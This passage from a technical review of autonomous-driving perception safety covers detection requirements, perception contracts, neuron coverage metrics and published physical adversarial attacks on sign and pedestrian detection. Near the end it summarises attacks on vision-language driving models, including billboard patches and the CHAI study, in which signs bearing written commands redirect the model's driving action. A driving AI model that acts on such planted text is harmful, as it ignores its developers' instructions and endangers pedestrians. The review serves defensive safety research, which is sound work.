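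Distance and size don't show whether misses are consecutive, so *The missing link* (2021) counts sequences of errors. Its "hazardous misperception pattern" pairs a driving situation with all the sequences of frame errors that would cause dangerous behaviour in it, such as turning across the path of an oncoming car that is too close. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, the pattern is 13 misses in a row, or at least 11 misses out of 13 if the tracker needs three detections. This is probably the most useful of these measures, because the tester counts what the requirement is about. Because the patterns should be rare, it needs a great deal of video in which people have tracked each pedestrian from frame to frame.

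Errors of the same size can also have very different consequences. Suppose the car begins its emergency stop when the estimated distance to the pedestrian falls to 21 metres. If the estimate is 5 metres too short, the car stops early, but if it is 5 metres too long, the car starts to react when she is 16 metres away and hits her at about 29 km/h. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) accounts for this difference in the design of the component. In its running example, a controller uses camera images to balance a pendulum upright. The controller would succeed with perfect perception, but noisy images make some errors inevitable, so the designers try to limit those that carry a high risk of letting the pendulum fall.

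The drawback of weighting by consequence is that the score no longer depends only on the detector. The same network would score better in a car with stronger brakes or a lower speed limit. A supplier therefore can't quote one figure to every manufacturer, although safety arguably depends on these factors too.

### Three published sets of requirements

Researchers have published a few complete examples. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and the SMIRK team adapted many of them for rural roads. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, shows how to apply a recent standard on AI in road vehicles to stop sign detection.

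| Requirement | Pedestrian crossing (2020) | SMIRK (2022) | Stop signs (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 m | 80 m, or 50 m for the miss rate | 80 m |
| Single frames | No separate limit | At least 93% correct; at most 7% missed | At least 95% detected |
| Sequences | At most 1 miss in 5 frames | At most 1 miss in 5 frames, in 99% of sequences | No limit |
| Position error | 50 cm | 50 cm | 1.2 m |
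| False detections | Not covered | At most 1 per 1,000 images | At most 1% of frames |

The crossing requirements start from a rule that the whole car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The distance of 50 metres is based on comfortable braking from 60 km/h on a damp road, which Gauerhof and colleagues take to slow the car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, the car would stop in only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the software 1.5 seconds to become confident and react, which seems sensible, but the derivation doesn't mention this allowance. One miss in five frames is acceptable because the next stage of the software ignores changes that last a single frame.

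Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the five-frame rule, but their detector would probably have failed it. If the detector missed 29 percent of frames at random, about 45 percent of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. They conclude that a public data set such as JAAD is not enough to meet their requirements, partly because most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

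SMIRK provides more evidence, all of it from a simulator. The system works in clear daylight on a single-lane country road with at most one pedestrian. A radar first finds an object on a collision course, then a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. To prevent false alarms, a second network, the out-of-distribution check, rejects images unlike the training data. The team considered a missed pedestrian a more severe hazard than an unnecessary emergency stop, but one that the driver could still control by braking. A driver has almost no chance of counteracting an unnecessary stop.

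Independent testers ran the component on 208,884 new images. Without the out-of-distribution check, it produced about 2 false detections per 1,000 images within 80 metres, which is twice the limit. With the check, the rate fell to 0.15 per 1,000. But the check also rejected real people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to about 2,900, or 3.2 percent of images, which is still within the 7 percent limit.

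The sequence requirement, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences, but the results tables in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* use a limit of 3 percent. The component with the check scored 2.3 percent, which meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit. Without the check it scored 0.13 percent but made too many false detections. Neither version therefore met all the written requirements.

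The misses in the SMIRK counts were also far from independent. Without the check, the component missed 0.14 percent of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002 percent of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more of them. The actual share was about 70 times higher. The misses that the check added were concentrated on particular people. Misses of adult men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of adult women rose only from 74 to 87. The simulator has few human figures, so the cause may be as trivial as one man's clothes, but such a cause would persist from frame to frame, and a per-frame average would hide it.

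Good detection didn't always prevent a collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person in the first possible frame every time and began to brake, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had too little room to stop and had barely slowed when it hit her.

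Hawkins gives the clearest account of where a per-frame figure should come from. Safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car expects to meet to get the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then work out how many frames of detection the rest of the software needs, and at what distance from the sign. The published derivation doesn't give the permissible number, so a reader can't check that 95 percent of frames follows from it. A component could meet the 95 percent requirement and still never detect one sign in twenty in any frame. The limit on false detections is also loose by itself. At 10 frames per second, 1 percent of frames could mean 360 false stop signs an hour, and later software would have to remove nearly all of them.

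Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90. He warns that engineers must show that this threshold satisfies all three, but that may be impossible. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs with no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, yet it fails the requirement to detect signs in 95 percent of frames. For position, he asks engineers to show that a box with too little overlap is also more than 1.2 metres out of position. Safety depends on the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out of position has too little overlap. It would be safer to test the three requirements separately and use mAP only to compare candidate networks during development.

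### Perception contracts

All these thresholds apply to the detector, so engineers have to argue separately that they are strict enough for the car to be safe. A perception contract starts from the controller and specifies how large a perception error the controller can tolerate.

Suppose the car starts an emergency stop when the estimated distance to the pedestrian falls to 25 metres. It needs 21 metres to stop, so it can tolerate an overestimate of about 4 metres. It also travels 1.4 metres between frames, which reduces the margin to a little under 3 metres. The contract is that the network never overestimates the distance by more than this margin. Underestimates don't endanger the pedestrian, but a separate limit would be needed to prevent unnecessary braking. If the network fails to detect her, the car behaves as if she were infinitely far away, an error larger than any margin.

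Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract formally. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, and M(x) the set of estimates that the contract allows in that state. Let R be a set of safe states within which the controller could keep the car if its perception were perfect. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- conformance, meaning that for every state in R and every condition covered, such as rain or fog, the component's actual estimate lies in M(x);
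- correctness, meaning that the controller keeps the car in R whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

Engineers can prove correctness with established control theory methods because it involves only the controller and the car's motion. Conformance depends on how a neural network responds to real images, so they can't prove it in the same way. Researchers in earlier work on lane-keeping checked conformance against recorded data instead. The contract replaces a vague question about pedestrians with a precise one about error sizes, but engineers still have to answer it by testing.

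Designers can also work in the opposite direction, by measuring an existing vision component's errors and then designing a controller to tolerate them. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) takes this approach and produces a safety proof along with the controller, although the method can fail if the errors are too large. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses contracts as an interface, so engineers can pair any vision component with any controller that follows the same format. Its contracts need only be approximately correct, because perception is partly random.

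A car on the road has no access to its true state, so it can't check directly whether its perception meets the contract. Miao and colleagues instead use the contract to calculate all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the camera software estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away in fog, and the contract allows for an error of 8 metres, the car behaves as if the obstacle were 22 metres away.

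Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cars with camera-based cruise control, in various kinds of weather. Of 45 scenarios where the original system violated its safety limits, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and the corrected journeys took only 2.8 percent longer on average. The researchers had learned the reversed contract from data, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to errors that the contract didn't cover.

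## How much of the input space has been tested?

Engineers can check a vision component against a contract, or against a limit on missed pedestrians, only on the images they have. If all of those images come from sunny streets, a good result is weak evidence that the component works in fog, so engineers also want to know how much of the possible input their tests have covered. Counted image by image, tests always cover almost none of it, because a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10 to the power of 2.2 million different images.

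A coverage metric measures the share of items on a list, such as lines of code, units of the network or kinds of weather, that the tests have reached. These items stand in for the possible input images, which are too numerous to count. The share is useful as evidence only if reaching more items makes finding a fault more likely.

### Coverage of ordinary code

Suppose a conventional program brakes if the camera or the radar reports an object and the car is moving. In the language of testing, the whole rule is a decision and its three parts are conditions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give four tests for a decision of this shape, which translate as follows:

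| Test | Camera reports object | Radar reports object | Car is moving | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Don't brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |

Statement coverage is the share of program statements that ran at least once, and test 2 is enough to run the braking statement. Branch coverage also requires the decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. Those two tests also make each condition true once and false once.

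Suppose a programmer has inverted the radar signal, so that the program takes "no object" to mean "object". Tests 1 and 2 still give the right results, because the car is stationary in test 1 and the camera reports the object in test 2. The error appears only in tests 3 and 4, where the radar alone determines the result.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) rules out this kind of gap. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) describes it as requiring tests to show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome. In the table, tests 2 and 3 differ only in the camera, 3 and 4 only in the radar, and 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. Twelve independent conditions have 4,096 combinations, but as few as 13 tests can satisfy MC/DC.

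Aviation guidelines require MC/DC only for the most critical software, but *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports that many developers in an industry survey still called the cost exorbitant. The justification for using MC/DC is partly a lack of alternatives. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, so the industry relied on structural coverage as one measure of how complete its testing was. A gap in coverage is at least informative, because an engineer can read the untested code and decide whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

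### One image runs all the code

Code coverage is close to useless for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the code that runs a trained network multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero in the same way for every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, three of which steered a car from camera images. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in all 15, and one was enough for most of them.

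MC/DC doesn't help either. If the step that sets negative results to zero counts as a decision, it has only one condition, and a single image will almost certainly exercise both outcomes somewhere in the network.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines numbers from the previous layer of the network and passes on one number of its own. The tester rescales the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses a threshold t. A neuron n is covered if its output exceeds t for at least one image x in the test set T:

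neuron coverage = (number of neurons with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

The argument for the measure is that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature, such as a nose or the colour red. A network that distinguishes faces from cars might fail only on a clown with a red nose, which random tests would rarely include. When t was 0.75, ten random images covered only 2.5 to 3.9 percent of the neurons in the three steering networks.

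These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of DAVE-2, Nvidia's steering network, using unaltered road images. Coverage was 78 percent with t at 0, 13 percent at 0.2 and 0.7 percent at 0.75, and no safety requirement determines which figure to report. High coverage can also be reached quickly. Starting from 12 images, Pei and colleagues generated tests that covered every neuron they counted in each steering network in about 12 seconds, though they left out the layers whose neurons were hardest to activate.

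Other researchers measured coverage in finer units. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several variants. One of them, *k*-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC itself. They treat a neuron in one layer as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Under sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if

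- the condition neuron switches between active and inactive;
- no other neuron in its layer switches;
- the decision neuron switches too.

Three companion criteria also use changes in the size of a neuron's output. Covering pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers is much more demanding than neuron coverage, since two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs. Sun and colleagues hoped this approach would help developers find bugs and compare networks in safety arguments.

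The analogy with MC/DC fails because testers cannot tell whether one neuron affects another "correctly", the word Chilenski and Miller use in their description. The braking requirement specifies what should happen when only the radar report changes, but no requirement specifies what one neuron should do when another switches off. The tester can therefore check only the network's final answer. Covering a pair shows that one neuron can influence the other, not that it should.

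### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. The first evidence against this came from DeepXplore itself, which alters images until several networks give different outputs for them and can try to raise neuron coverage at the same time. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of these disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the altered images were more varied, and many disagreements can come from the same flaw.

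Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took two standard algorithms for generating adversarial examples, added a term that rewards activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two steering networks. For each network and algorithm, they then calculated how neuron coverage at each of four thresholds correlated with the share of images that fooled the network.

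Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, both from a network that reads handwritten digits, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, a pattern found in 44 of the 64 correlations.

This is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, and Harel-Canada and colleagues limit their warning to roughly that, without claiming that the measure is useless. Their experiment is weaker evidence about test sets that weren't optimised for coverage, because the algorithm optimised for attack success and coverage at the same time. As the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65 to 35 percent, but some of that fall may be due to optimising for two goals rather than to coverage itself.

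The favourable results have the same problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tests more likely found faults because they were generated by searching for adversarial examples than because they had high coverage. Adversarial examples occurred throughout the finely divided space the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it.

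In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a successor, neural coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC doesn't behave like coverage, because it can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

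Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

More broadly, Kim and colleagues criticize coverage studies for almost always counting only adversarial examples as faults. A coverage metric for road safety should also help find failures that are not adversarial examples, such as a detector missing a pedestrian because of her umbrella. They recommend judging the metrics by real faults or by faults that researchers plant, but no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

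On present evidence, neuron coverage is at most a way to make generated tests more varied. A certifier would have no good reason to expect fewer missed pedestrians at 90 percent coverage than at 50 percent. Some researchers still defend the analogy with code coverage, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats it as a reason to measure neuron activity.

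### Coverage of driving conditions

The alternative is to list conditions in the world, such as rain at night, instead of parts of the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that structural measures take a lot of work when developers keep retraining a model. Retraining can change what every neuron does, which makes the old figure obsolete, but it doesn't change the list of conditions.

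Suppose engineers describe the operational design domain with five factors (weather, light, road type, distance to the pedestrian and clothing) and give each factor four values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If most faults depend on one factor or on two together, the engineers can aim to cover every pair of values instead. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, so there are 160 pairs. One test covers 10 of them, which means that at least 16 tests are necessary, and 16 well-chosen tests are enough:

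| | Day | Low sun | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Rain | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Fog | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Snow | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Each cell is one test. Its three digits give the road type, distance and clothing, each numbered from 1 to 4, so the test in daytime rain uses road type 2, distance 3 and clothing 4. Each of the 160 pairs occurs exactly once in the table. If a pair is impossible, such as low sun in dense fog, the engineers remove it from the list and adjust the tests.

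Engineers can also use the list to look for gaps in images they already have, as Herd and colleagues did. Here the missing pairs are more informative than the percentage. A collection from one clear, dry summer could contain every pair that doesn't involve rain, fog or snow. Its pairwise coverage would be 112 out of 160, or 70 percent, which could seem adequate even though the data set includes no bad weather.

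The 16 tests achieve full pairwise coverage, but they cover only 160 of the 640 ways to combine values of three factors. If the detector fails only for people in dark clothing in rain at night, the tests have a one-in-four chance of including that combination. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests.

A single pass is also weak evidence about its own cell. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in rain at night, the one test of that pair will probably pass. The failure-free rule requires about 3,000 encounters without a miss, drawn at random from the cell, to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. That comes to about 48,000 encounters for the 16 combinations of weather and light and 3 million for all 1,024 combinations. The share of cells passed also doesn't give the failure rate on the road, because some conditions are far more common than others.

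*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that test inputs must represent the operational design domain and be capable of exposing failures. It suggests testing edge cases and covering equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike. In ordinary code, a tester can often justify a class by reading the program. If the program compares the car's speed only with 30 and 50 km/h, then 35 and 45 km/h belong in the same class. Nobody can read such limits from a neural network, so a class such as "rain" may combine a drizzle that the detector handles easily with a downpour in which it fails.

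The most serious limitation of pairwise coverage is that it includes only the factors an engineer has thought to list. All 16 tests could use pedestrians without umbrellas, and coverage would still be 100 percent. An engineer who thought of umbrellas could add them as a sixth factor, present or absent, with only 40 more pairs to cover.

One proposed remedy is to have a second network find the factors. In Kim and colleagues' method, input domain coverage, this network compresses each image into a short list of learned features, and the tester counts combinations of those features. They report that the measure correlates strongly with fault detection, which most neuron-based measures do not. However, the second network also learns its features from images, so if nobody in its training images has an umbrella, it is unlikely to learn a feature for umbrellas.

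## What can attacks on cameras do to a vehicle?

Ordinary driving reveals a gap in testing only when the right pedestrian, clothing and weather occur together by chance. An attacker can search for a failure deliberately and then try to reproduce it in every car that runs the same software. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed patterns can make vision components fail outdoors. But *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that few studies measure how often such a failure makes a car do something dangerous.

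### What an attacker wants and needs

An attacker could try to cause any of four kinds of error. A hiding attack makes the vision component miss something real, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it detect something that isn't there, so that the car brakes unnecessarily. A misclassification attack makes it classify one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attack on lane detection makes it detect a false lane, which could steer the car out of its real one. Curran and colleagues cite lane attacks that alter the road surface but give no success rates for them. The experiments below concern signs and pedestrians.

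Most published attacks place a pattern on or near the object, for example stickers on a sign or a poster in a bus shelter. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a pattern that covers a whole vehicle so that it works from more angles. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a sticker on the camera instead, so the attacker has to reach the car. Researchers have also disturbed cameras from outside with infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference.

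Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and parameters and can calculate which changes to an image will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Someone with no access to the car's network can still try a transfer attack, designing a pattern that fools a publicly available network and hoping it fools the car's network too.

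### The altered stop signs

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". This was a white-box attack on a classifier they had trained themselves, which distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91 percent accuracy. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the classifier mislabeled it every time. A version that looked more like graffiti worked in two thirds of the photographs.

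The sign was then filmed with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames, although it had read the unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the attacker's label in 87.5 percent of frames.

These tests did not use an automated car. The researchers cropped each image by hand to frame the sign neatly for the classifier. With rougher cropping, the first classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for about 70 percent of images and the second for about 60 percent, though both still misclassified at least 90 percent. The most distant still photograph was taken from 40 feet (12 metres). A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), claims that the sign can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint",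 which goes well beyond the evidence.

A car also needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole image before labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool the usual detectors of the time. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool YOLO, a widely used detector.

### From missed frames to missed stops

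Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether fooling a detector is enough to make a car run a stop sign. They used three published hiding attacks against four detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from a driver's path along the road and measured how often each detector found the sign at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then applied these detection rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and drove it at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

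The most successful attack, against the detector YOLO v2, had an average success rate of 71 percent. Yet neither this attack nor any of the others caused the car to run the stop sign. The detection rates show why:

| Distance to sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
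| 20 to 45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The 71 percent is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector could not find even an unaltered sign. The attack reduced detection only in the last 10 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², so it must have detected the sign and begun to brake by the time it is that close.

Once the car has detected the sign, its tracking software can compensate for later misses. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker starts following an object after detections in four consecutive frames and drops it only after six consecutive misses. A hiding attack must therefore either prevent the tracker from starting to follow the sign or make it lose the sign before the car reaches its braking point.

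Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where detection determines whether the car stops. The car then failed to stop in about 70 percent of runs on average, up from zero. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned attack succeeded in 10 percent of runs at 25 mph, 80 percent at 30 mph and 100 percent at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

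Stronger brakes gave some protection against the original attack on YOLO v5. In a separate comparison at 35 mph, the attack caused violations in up to half of the runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none at 6 m/s². The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98 percent of runs across the same settings. One of those settings kept a track through 40 missed frames, but that doesn't help if the tracker never detects the sign.

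The simulation drops detections independently from frame to frame, but real misses can cluster, as with the pedestrian carrying an umbrella. One of the original attacks made YOLO v3 miss about 10 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of any given six frames is about one in a million, but it could be several percent if they cluster. A violation rate that low could easily produce no violations in only ten runs at each speed, so the original attacks may be somewhat more dangerous than they appeared in the tests.

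The same study tested a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. The original design led to a collision in 47 percent of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in 82 percent. The results table has no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern. Even so, the result weakens any general claim that attacks on detectors are made harmless by the software that processes the detector's output.

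### Four cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers tested altered signs on four real car models from popular American-market brands, all from 2023 or 2024. They applied three published hiding attacks, each designed against two public networks, to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. They did not measure whether the car would have braked.

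| Car | Stores a sign it has detected? | Successful attacks on stop sign | Successful attacks on speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 of 6 | Not supported |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked in all three of their runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers. Each combination had only three runs, and three failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent. But the 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, which makes it very unlikely that most of these attacks work reliably on these cars.

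Wang and colleagues suggest that one cause may be the way cars store signs. They displayed a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign.

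The explanation is plausible but fits the four cars poorly. Car 1 resisted every attack without storing signs, while Car 2 stores them and is the only car the attacks fooled. The sample is too small to separate the effect of storage from other differences between the cars. A simpler explanation is that patterns designed against public networks often fail to transfer to a manufacturer's own network.

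The results may not extend to all cars either. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the American cars with sign recognition sold in 2023, but that figure includes all sales by the brands involved, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands. In the earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions, although the attackers had no knowledge of its network.

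### Hidden signs and false signs

Storing signs makes hiding attacks harder, but it makes appearing attacks easier. Suppose that a one-second view is enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each second with probability f, independently of the other seconds. Over an approach of m seconds, the two probabilities of success are

hiding a real sign: fᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

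If f is 0.5 and the approach lasts five seconds, the hiding attack succeeds 3 percent of the time and the appearing attack 97 percent. In both cases, an average of 50 percent of frames would have an error.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to new outdoor measurements of the published attacks. The method of Eykholt and colleagues, adapted to detectors, hid a stop sign in 57 percent of frames but had only an estimated 6.6 percent chance of hiding it for a whole approach. Another method, with white-box access, had an estimated 45 percent chance of hiding a sign and an 88 percent chance of creating a false one. These estimates fell to 12 and 64 percent when the attack had to transfer to other networks. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks, so their low success rate is weak evidence that the cars would resist false signs.

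The calculation also shows a problem with testing at low speed. The researchers drove the four cars at 5 mph for safety, so each 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second would keep it hidden for 22 seconds in about 10 percent of approaches, but for 3 seconds in 73 percent. If storage protected the cars, that protection would be much weaker at normal speeds.

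Tracking gives some defence against a false sign that flickers in and out of view. But a tracker that needs four consecutive detections accepts a steady false sign in a fifth of a second at 20 frames per second, and the planner then brakes as it would for a real sign.

The planner cannot brake for an object that an attack hides completely, but it can reduce the danger by approaching junctions slowly. A slower car can start braking closer to the sign, where the attacks in the 2023 simulations were generally weaker.

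The effect of misclassification is harder to predict. If a car reads a sign as "45" from far away and "stop" from nearby, the outcome depends on whether the later reading replaces the stored one. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Driving software that produces text

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and produces text, to describe the scene and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such models in a driving simulator. They placed adversarial patterns on a bus shelter's advertising panel beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The attack was black-box but needed about 6,000 queries for each pattern.

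The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of frames with the patterns in place, and made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8 to 6.3 percent of frames without them. At the crossing, the attacker wanted the car to accelerate while a pedestrian was in its path. The models mentioned the pedestrian in 90 to 95 percent of frames without the pattern, but in only 21 to 48 percent with it.

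The errors also persisted. The researchers sampled the models' output every half second, and the longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 samples, or roughly three to four seconds. A filter that waits for three to five samples to agree would therefore let them through. These durations need checking, however, because the billboard becomes visible from about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That allows only about seven samples, while the paper reports 8 to 12 per trial.

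Fernandez and colleagues report no collision rate, so their results show unsafe advice, not crashes. They also did no physical tests. The attack is still worrying because the pattern is not on the pedestrian or any road sign. An advertisement elsewhere in the image changes the model's description of the scene while the pedestrian remains in plain view.

Vision-language models can also follow written instructions in an image. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* by showing models signs with readable commands. The attack succeeded in 81.8 percent of cases against DriveLM, a driving model, and in at least 87 percent on a real robotic vehicle. The sign's design mattered as well as its wording. In one example, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in different colours.

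Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model and knows the general instructions its developers gave it. A conventional detector is not vulnerable in this way because it does not act on the meaning of arbitrary text. Developers who add a language model to help a car handle unusual situations may therefore give attackers a new way to influence it.

### How serious is the danger?

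Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that errors in perception can spread through planning and control and cause the whole system to fail, because these stages act on perception's output with little or no human oversight. The simulations with redesigned stop signs and T-shirts support this view.

The tests on commercial cars suggest the opposite, and much of the disagreement is about how much an attacker can learn about a car's network. Eykholt and colleagues justified their white-box attack partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the network. Wang and colleagues argue that there is no effective general way to do this for commercial sign recognition systems. If they are right, most attackers have to build their attacks on other models and hope they transfer, which they usually failed to do in the tests. But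 an average success rate understates what a persistent attacker could do, because the attacker needs only one pattern that works. Two of the six altered stop signs fooled Car 2 every time.

A sceptic could also object that sabotaging a stop sign doesn't require a neural network. Covering the sign or taking it down takes no expertise and affects human drivers as well as every make of car. Putting up a false stop sign is similarly easy. This objection is strong for road signs, where adversarial patterns probably add little to a risk that road authorities already manage.

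The main advantage of an adversarial pattern is that people may not notice it. A driver who sees a covered sign may report it, but a stop sign with a few stickers still looks like a stop sign to people and could stay in place for weeks. An attacker could also show a pattern on a display and then remove the display. Neither method would work well against a car with a reliable stored map that includes the sign, because the map would show a stop sign there whatever the camera detected.

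The comparison with simple sabotage is less reassuring when the target is a pedestrian, because no obvious low-tech method does the same thing as a poster that makes a car ignore people at a crossing. But the evidence for the poster attack comes from research models in a simulator, and the printed T-shirt mainly endangers the person who chooses to wear it. Camera attacks therefore look like a minor threat to today's sign recognition, and a potentially serious one to cars that would rely on cameras alone to detect people.

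None of the studies described here reports a confirmed malicious attack on a public road. However, they are experiments and technical reviews that did not search crash or police records, so they are weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An investigator could also mistake an attack for an ordinary detection failure if nobody examined the sign or poster before it disappeared.

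## How is adversarial robustness measured and proved?

An altered stop sign that fools a car shows only that one attack works on one network. To compare networks, or to claim that a network resists attack, engineers need a measure that doesn't depend on a particular attack. They usually begin by defining robustness for a single image.

### A definition and three scores

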